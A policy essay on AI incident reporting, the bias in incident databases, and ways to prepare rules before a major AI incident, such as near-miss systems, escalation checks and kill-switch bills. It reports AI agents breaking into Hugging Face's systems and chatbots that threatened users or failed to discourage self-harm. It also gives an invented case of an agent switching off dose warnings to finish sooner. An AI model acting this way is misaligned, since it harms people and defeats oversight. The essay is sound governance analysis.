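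Uneven press reporting can badly distort an estimate of a rule's coverage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule covers 80 of 100 recorded incidents, for an apparent coverage of 80%. If the press reports 20% of the incidents inside the rule and 1% of those outside it, there were actually 400 incidents inside and 2,000 outside. Assuming all the incidents are equally harmful, the rule's coverage is about 17%. Coverage is especially likely to be overestimated for rules written after vivid failures, because newspapers and legislators respond to the same kinds of event.

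*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and concluded that they were neither complete nor representative. Nearly all the reports were in English, and a few people had submitted hundreds each. The number of articles attached to an incident is also an unreliable measure of media interest, because one submitter reported stopping the search when new articles added nothing or time ran out. An earlier study, *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), found that Tesla had the most incidents of any company using the systems involved, with 39. That probably reflects the visibility of car crashes as much as the danger of Tesla's software.

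The database is still useful for studying how people react. Richards and colleagues found that incidents with no known developer or user made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with recorded responses. Most of them involved deepfakes. At one New Jersey high school, parents, police and lawmakers responded to reports of fake nude pictures of students, although investigators had not recovered any of the images. The case is good evidence of what draws attention, but it is poor evidence of how common such pictures are.

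Press attention also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) predicts more reports when AI is in the news and fewer as particular systems become routine, whether or not those systems become safer. Aviation has the same problem, despite much better records. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites research that found news coverage per fatal air accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while accidents became rarer. It also cites a study of American airlines in which voluntary safety reports tended to increase after accidents. Reports may therefore rise after a disaster only because more people are looking for problems.

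The third problem is that the databases do not count uses. The number of recorded incidents equals the number of uses, times the chance of harm per use, times the chance that somebody records the harm. A rising total could come from an increase in any of the three.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate changes in reported incidents from changes in American conversations in which people sought a chatbot's help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The researchers then used OpenAI's published figures and estimates of chatbot use to work out what had happened in the conversations.

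| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | About 60% | About 33% |

By these estimates, chatbots became safer per conversation, but the total number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds. A legislator could reasonably care about either measure. The estimates are rough because the researchers assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. Given the uncertainty, they put the probability that use had grown while harm per use had fallen at only 59%. They could not classify the trend for cyberattacks and deepfake scams because attackers do not publish how many attempts they make.

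The closest thing to a measurement of how well rules cover AI risks concerns a rule that predates modern AI, the US securities law requirement that listed companies disclose risks that would matter to a reasonable investor. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined three databases into a set of 9,001 AI incidents and compared 1,901 of them with the filings of the companies involved. In half of those cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing.

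Company filings named the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. Alphabet's filings, for example, covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search engine reportedly cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Only 5% of the incidents involved a risk that the company first disclosed afterwards.

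These percentages count minor and severe incidents equally, and they reflect the databases' bias towards dramatic events. If the press misses most harms to society, the filings cover an even smaller share of harms than the study suggests. The result also shows that a rule can miss diffuse harm even when no accident shaped it, since this one was written around investors' interests.

Better measurement would need data that companies hold. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that outsiders cannot analyse incident records that developers keep private. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends working directly with organisations that use AI, and combining their audit data with logs of failures caught in time. The data on driverless cars come closest to this. Waymo publishes its mileage and must report its crashes,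 but it has not published how often its cars meet closed lanes.

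## What can be prepared before a major AI incident

A legislature that writes AI rules before a major incident may draw the boundary in the wrong place, as California did when it made most of its incident reports depend on injuries, but one that waits may act only after irreversible harm. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in 1980. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do, and by the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive.

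The cost of an early mistake depends largely on how easily legislators can correct it. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 2% chance of a $10 billion AI disaster in the next two years, and that the right rule would halve that chance. Legislators have a 50% chance of picking the right rule today and will know which one it is in two years. Acting now prevents $50 million of expected harm. If the rule costs companies $20 million a year, or $40 million over the two years, acting now is slightly better than waiting. But if a wrong rule would stay in force for another ten years, the expected cost rises by $100 million, and waiting is better.

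### Four views on when to act

People who want to legislate now point out that laws take a long time. The EU's AI Act entered into force more than three years after the Commission proposed it. In California, a new law usually takes effect the following January, as Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Anything faster needs a two-thirds vote or a special route such as an executive order. If legislators start work on a bill only after an incident, it may therefore not take effect before the next one.

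Early laws often depend on terms that nobody has tested in practice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives the example of a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report.

Another view is that governments should gather evidence first, and Carnegie's November 2026 report on California explains in detail how. It builds on the "trust but verify" principle from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), under which companies publish the evidence behind their own safety practices and public bodies check it. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for building rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms".

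So far California has relied more on trusting AI companies than on checking them. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments. Enforcement therefore depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to become better at evaluating models. They expect a few early choices to shape its policy for years, including how much detail companies must publish and how officials sort incident reports. California has since adopted two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one, whereas Illinois requires an annual independent audit.

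In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that evidence is indispensable but think that demanding too much of it can prevent governments from getting any. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Weak evidence may justify postponing a ban on some kind of model, but not a duty to register models or report incidents, because such duties produce the missing evidence.

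The existing evidence is also biased. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could later use in court. A good safety record can mislead people too. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

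Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, from whistleblower protection to independent risk assessments. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one as of February 2025. They call the cost of extra paperwork practically negligible, which is plausible for registering a model but less so for an outside assessment of every frontier system.

They also complain that a well-known 2024 call for evidence-based policy left out the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors. The Carnegie report is more open, stating that one contributor has moved to Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the California office that receives incident reports.

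In practice the two approaches are similar, because SB 53 consists mostly of process rules. Both face the same difficulty, because evidence changes a law only if legislators act on it. The July attack on Hugging Face showed that California's reporting categories were too narrow, but legislators had not changed them by early December.

The cases described so far offer a good argument for relying on existing law, since general laws on negligence, consumer protection and data often applied before any AI rule did. Under those laws, a court can award damages without deciding what counts as AI. *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks existing cybersecurity laws are probably sufficient.

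In September a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems, not damages (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The next day, at a Senate hearing, the Republican senator Josh Hawley argued for liability, saying "if you break it, you pay for it". He wants AI developers to face product-liability standards (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

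Liability gives companies too little reason to prevent the largest harms, because a company worth $100 billion cannot pay for $1 trillion of damage. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* adds that courts and state attorneys general may lack the expertise to judge complex AI systems. Liability can also discourage companies from recording dangers unless another law requires them to.

### Against waiting for a wake-up call

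The fourth view is that advocates should prepare proposals and wait for a policy window. This worked for the 1938 drug law and the Oil Pollution Act, which supporters had promoted for years before a disaster got them passed. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht doubts that AI will provide such a convenient moment. He compares the hope for one to the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along its German border in the 1930s. The French had recognised the threat but prepared for the previous war, and German forces went around the line in 1940.

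Leicht's first reason is that near misses rarely become national news. Suppose an AI agent orders a dangerous pathogen and the seller becomes suspicious at the last moment. Specialists would put the case in their presentations, but few voters would hear of it. If AI disasters become more likely without small ones happening first, the public may notice nothing until a large one occurs. Job losses could also go unnoticed if companies hire slightly fewer people each year.

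He also expects people to discover AI's role too late. After a major cyberattack, officials would first have to deal with power cuts and ransom demands. They might tighten network security and learn only much later, after the policy window had closed, that AI had helped the attackers.

Finally, the first big shock may concern something other than catastrophic risk, such as deepfakes or unemployment. Privacy campaigners or trade unions would then lead the debate, and people who work on catastrophic risks would have little influence. Politicians would take sides, and a later incident that did involve catastrophic risk would change fewer minds. Leicht recommends getting better at tracing harms to AI quickly and forming alliances with those groups now.

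Some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that a disaster teaches people nothing unless they are already prepared to understand it. They imagine an AI system that kills thousands of intensive-care patients by different means in different hospitals. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, and most people have lost interest by the time investigators find the real cause. On this view, an event works as a warning shot only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and have some idea of what to do next.

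Others in the same movement think no catastrophe is necessary. Public concern grew quickly in 2026, and they expect milder incidents, job losses and patient persuasion to be enough. They add that advanced AI threatens politicians' own lives, which most hazards do not, and that governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. But the governments that understood this first responded by building the weapons, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

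### What happened after July 2026

Events in the second half of 2026 weaken the claim that only a deadly disaster can get politicians' attention. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody as far as is known, yet members of the House presented a bill two days after OpenAI took responsibility. On 18 September Governor Newsom ordered California's agencies to draw up recommendations by 16 November on kill switches, independent verification and wider incident reporting. But the attack harmed another company, so it was not a pure near miss. Earlier escapes without an outside victim had much less effect, which supports Leicht.

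AI's role came to light with OpenAI's admission, only five days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. This speed was partly luck, because OpenAI had detailed records and chose to come forward. A criminal using a downloaded model would probably not keep such records or come forward. METR took another five weeks to correct OpenAI's account of why the agents had attacked, and by then the House bill was already public. In July, Klonick (2026) had warned in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the breach was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

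Leicht expected deepfakes to make headlines before more serious dangers, and Grok's fake nude images did. They led to a ban in Europe, but the reaction to OpenAI seven months later showed that attention had not run out. That reaction only partly followed old divisions. OpenAI asked for a stricter version of a law it had opposed, and Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 with its shutdown requirement, asked for advice on kill switches. Senators did split over whether slowing AI would help China. Five months is too short to tell whether positions have hardened, and Leicht's claim about later shocks can't be tested until there is a second large one.

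The hope that milder events will be enough has some support so far. The July attack led to investigations, lawsuits and an executive order, but neither California nor Congress has passed a new frontier AI statute in response. If either does so in 2027, the case for that hope will be much stronger.

### Near-miss reporting

In a near-miss system, somebody who saw the event describes it, and an agency looks for similar cases and warns others who might have the same problem. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. A duty to report only major harm would have missed more than 99% of those incidents.

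American aviation has the best-known incident reporting system. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

When the railway regulator copied this model, again with NASA in charge, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. AI developers may behave more like the railways, since they compete fiercely and share little technical information. Trade unions also help run another of aviation's reporting programmes, and the AI industry has almost none.

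Wei and Heim explain that learning from mistakes and punishing them usually require different systems, because people who fear a fine will not volunteer information. A government could therefore keep a confidential channel for near misses and a separate legal duty for serious harm. Delangue has instead called for mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*. Public reports would warn possible victims sooner, but they would also give companies more reason to make each event sound harmless.

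The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that not every near miss will meet the threshold for a formal report. Its members would have to write the reports, so it has a stake in where that threshold is set, but it is reasonable to worry about too many reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses in healthcare happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. If a state received 300 reports a year and each took an official two days, it would need about three full-time staff. California could easily afford that, though the number of AI near misses might be far higher.

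### Graded escalation and a worked example

Officials who receive many reports need a way to decide which are urgent. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose eight checks that lead to one of three results. "Escalate" means governments should coordinate an international response, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

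In an invented case, a hospital group uses an AI agent to tidy up its pharmacy software. To finish sooner, the agent switches off the warnings about dangerous doses. A pharmacist notices an hour later, before any patient has received a wrong dose. Hospitals in twelve countries use the same agent, and two of them reported similar trouble in the previous month.

| Check | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Did AI help cause the event? | Yes, the agent's log shows it |
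| 2. Does an exclusion apply, such as one for military systems? | No |
| 3. Did the AI help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal the model's weights, or did the developer lose control? | No, the agent stopped when told to |
| 4. Do earlier incidents share the cause? | Yes, so officials assess all three together |
| 5. Has severe harm occurred, at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | No |
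| 6. Does containing the problem require several countries to cooperate? | No, the developer can update every copy |
| 7. Is there permanent damage with effects abroad? | No |
| 8. Did a near miss reveal a fault that could affect others? | Yes |

The other hospitals would learn about the fault from the resulting alert. SB 53 would probably not require a report, because nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive its developer. The event would not be a serious incident under the EU's AI Act either. Without a separate near-miss system, the other hospitals would depend on the developer to tell them.

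Small changes in the facts would change the result. If the agent had kept running after its developer tried to stop it, officials would escalate the case immediately under the third check, even though no patient was harmed. If only one hospital used the agent and the fault could not occur elsewhere, officials would discard the case.

They would also discard it if the hospital blamed a faulty software update and never looked at the agent's log, so the scheme does not solve Leicht's problem of late discovery. When Gomez and colleagues applied the checks to ten real incidents, an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin was classed as "discard" because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

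The scheme's designers classified five of the other nine as "escalate", two as "alert" and two as "discard". This is a modest test, since they were applying their own scheme. Some results required judgement beyond the severity scale. Gomez and colleagues escalated Grok's fake images because of their combined severity, though they report that the images did not reach level 4 in any single category of harm.

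Some harms occur continuously rather than as distinct incidents. According to OpenAI, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of a mental health crisis. A rule that treated this as a reportable event would always be triggered. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a normal level and requiring a report when the figure rises well above it, as banks do with fraud losses. An increase from 0.07% to 0.10% would mean about 200,000 more people a week. Developers would first have to measure the same thing in the same way, which they currently do not do.

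### An independent investigation board

An incident report is only the company's first account of what happened. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. METR could study the July attack only because OpenAI gave it access, and it had to do so on OpenAI's terms.

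A board modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board would investigate severe incidents, and near misses it considered important, without needing an invitation. It would interview staff, bring in outside experts, and order the company to preserve its records. It would then publish the causes with recommendations. Wei and Heim think companies cooperate with the transport board partly because it cannot regulate them and is insulated from politics.

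For the same reason, nobody has to follow its advice, as Arizona showed after Uber's fatal crash. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would give a government agency a stronger role. Developers would have to make a national security case before releasing a system. They would also have to notify the agency of incidents, and the agency would then lead changes to their safety procedures. This should make reforms more likely, but companies would probably be more guarded with an agency that could force changes on them.

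An AI board would also have to work faster than the transport board, whose report on the Uber crash took twenty months. A developer may replace a model several times in that period. The AI board could publish preliminary findings within weeks, if it could hire enough people who understand frontier models and do not work for the companies that build them.

### Revisable thresholds, reviews and expiry dates

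A legislature can let an agency change a threshold that turns out to cover too much or too little. The agency proposes a new number, takes comments and publishes the final version, and the legislature doesn't have to amend the law. The EU can change its computing threshold in a similar way. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services a narrower power. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the office can designate federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's, but it can't use this power to expand the list of reportable events.

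An agency could also use several modest thresholds instead of one very high one. Gomez and colleagues point to the EU's rules on computer failures in finance, whose thresholds include more than 100,000 affected clients, a disruption of more than 24 hours and a loss of more than €100,000. SB 53's thresholds for a catastrophe are far higher.

Exact wording matters as much as the numbers. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Wei and Heim cite a study in which consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

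The main weakness of flexible thresholds is that an agency can loosen them as easily as it can tighten them. In 2025, the federal government loosened crash reporting rules for driverless cars without a vote in Congress. A legislature can limit this by setting minimum requirements in law and allowing the agency only to add to them.

Under a review clause, an official body starts examining the law on a fixed date and recommends changes. Legislators may ignore the advice, or the clause may leave out the part of the law that needs changing, as California's does.

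An expiry clause is stronger, because the law ends unless legislators renew it. In the example at the start of this section, it would prevent the extra $100 million in expected costs of leaving a wrong rule in force. But it can also end a good rule, since opponents only have to block the renewal. The US ban on many semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004 after ten years, and Congress did not replace it.

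Temporary powers can become permanent even when the law gives them an expiry date. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress set an expiry date for 16 surveillance powers, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Expiry clauses suit bans and emergency powers better than reporting duties, because the gap in reports when a duty lapses makes it harder to see whether incidents are becoming more common.

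### Bills and response plans drafted in advance

The House's AI Kill Switch Act, reported on 23 July in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), shows how quickly a prepared idea can become a bill after an incident. According to *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026), it would make leading AI companies build a way to shut their models down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order its use. The idea was at least two years old, having appeared in SB 1047. But acting quickly can put the wrong remedy into law, and a switch alone would have done little to stop the July attack.

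Drafters can reduce this risk by preparing two separate bills. The first would preserve evidence, require reports and start an investigation. Legislators could pass it within days because its contents don't depend on what went wrong. The second would contain bans or technical requirements, perhaps in several versions for different causes, and legislators would hold it until investigators reported their findings. This split follows Casper and colleagues' distinction between process and substance. California drafters could start from SB 1047's broader definition of a safety incident.

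International agreements need even more preparation. Within five months of the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in April 1986, governments adopted two treaties, one on early warning and one on emergency assistance. They could act that quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the necessary experts and because the Soviet Union was a member. No comparable body exists for AI.

Companies and agencies can also agree on what they would do before they agree on how likely a disaster is. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha proposes a public registry of response plans. An independent panel would choose scenarios, such as an AI agent attacking another company. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. The registry's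 staff would then look for gaps, such as every plan assuming that someone else would shut down the servers. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) also argue for emergency plans, focusing on systems that escape human control.

Companies have reasons to resist such a registry. They may prefer a vague plan that lets them decide later, because a precise one could oblige them to stop a profitable service while competitors continue. Mengesha suggests that companies deposit money, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Regulators would still have to prove that the agreed trigger had occurred, which would be difficult if only the company had the records.
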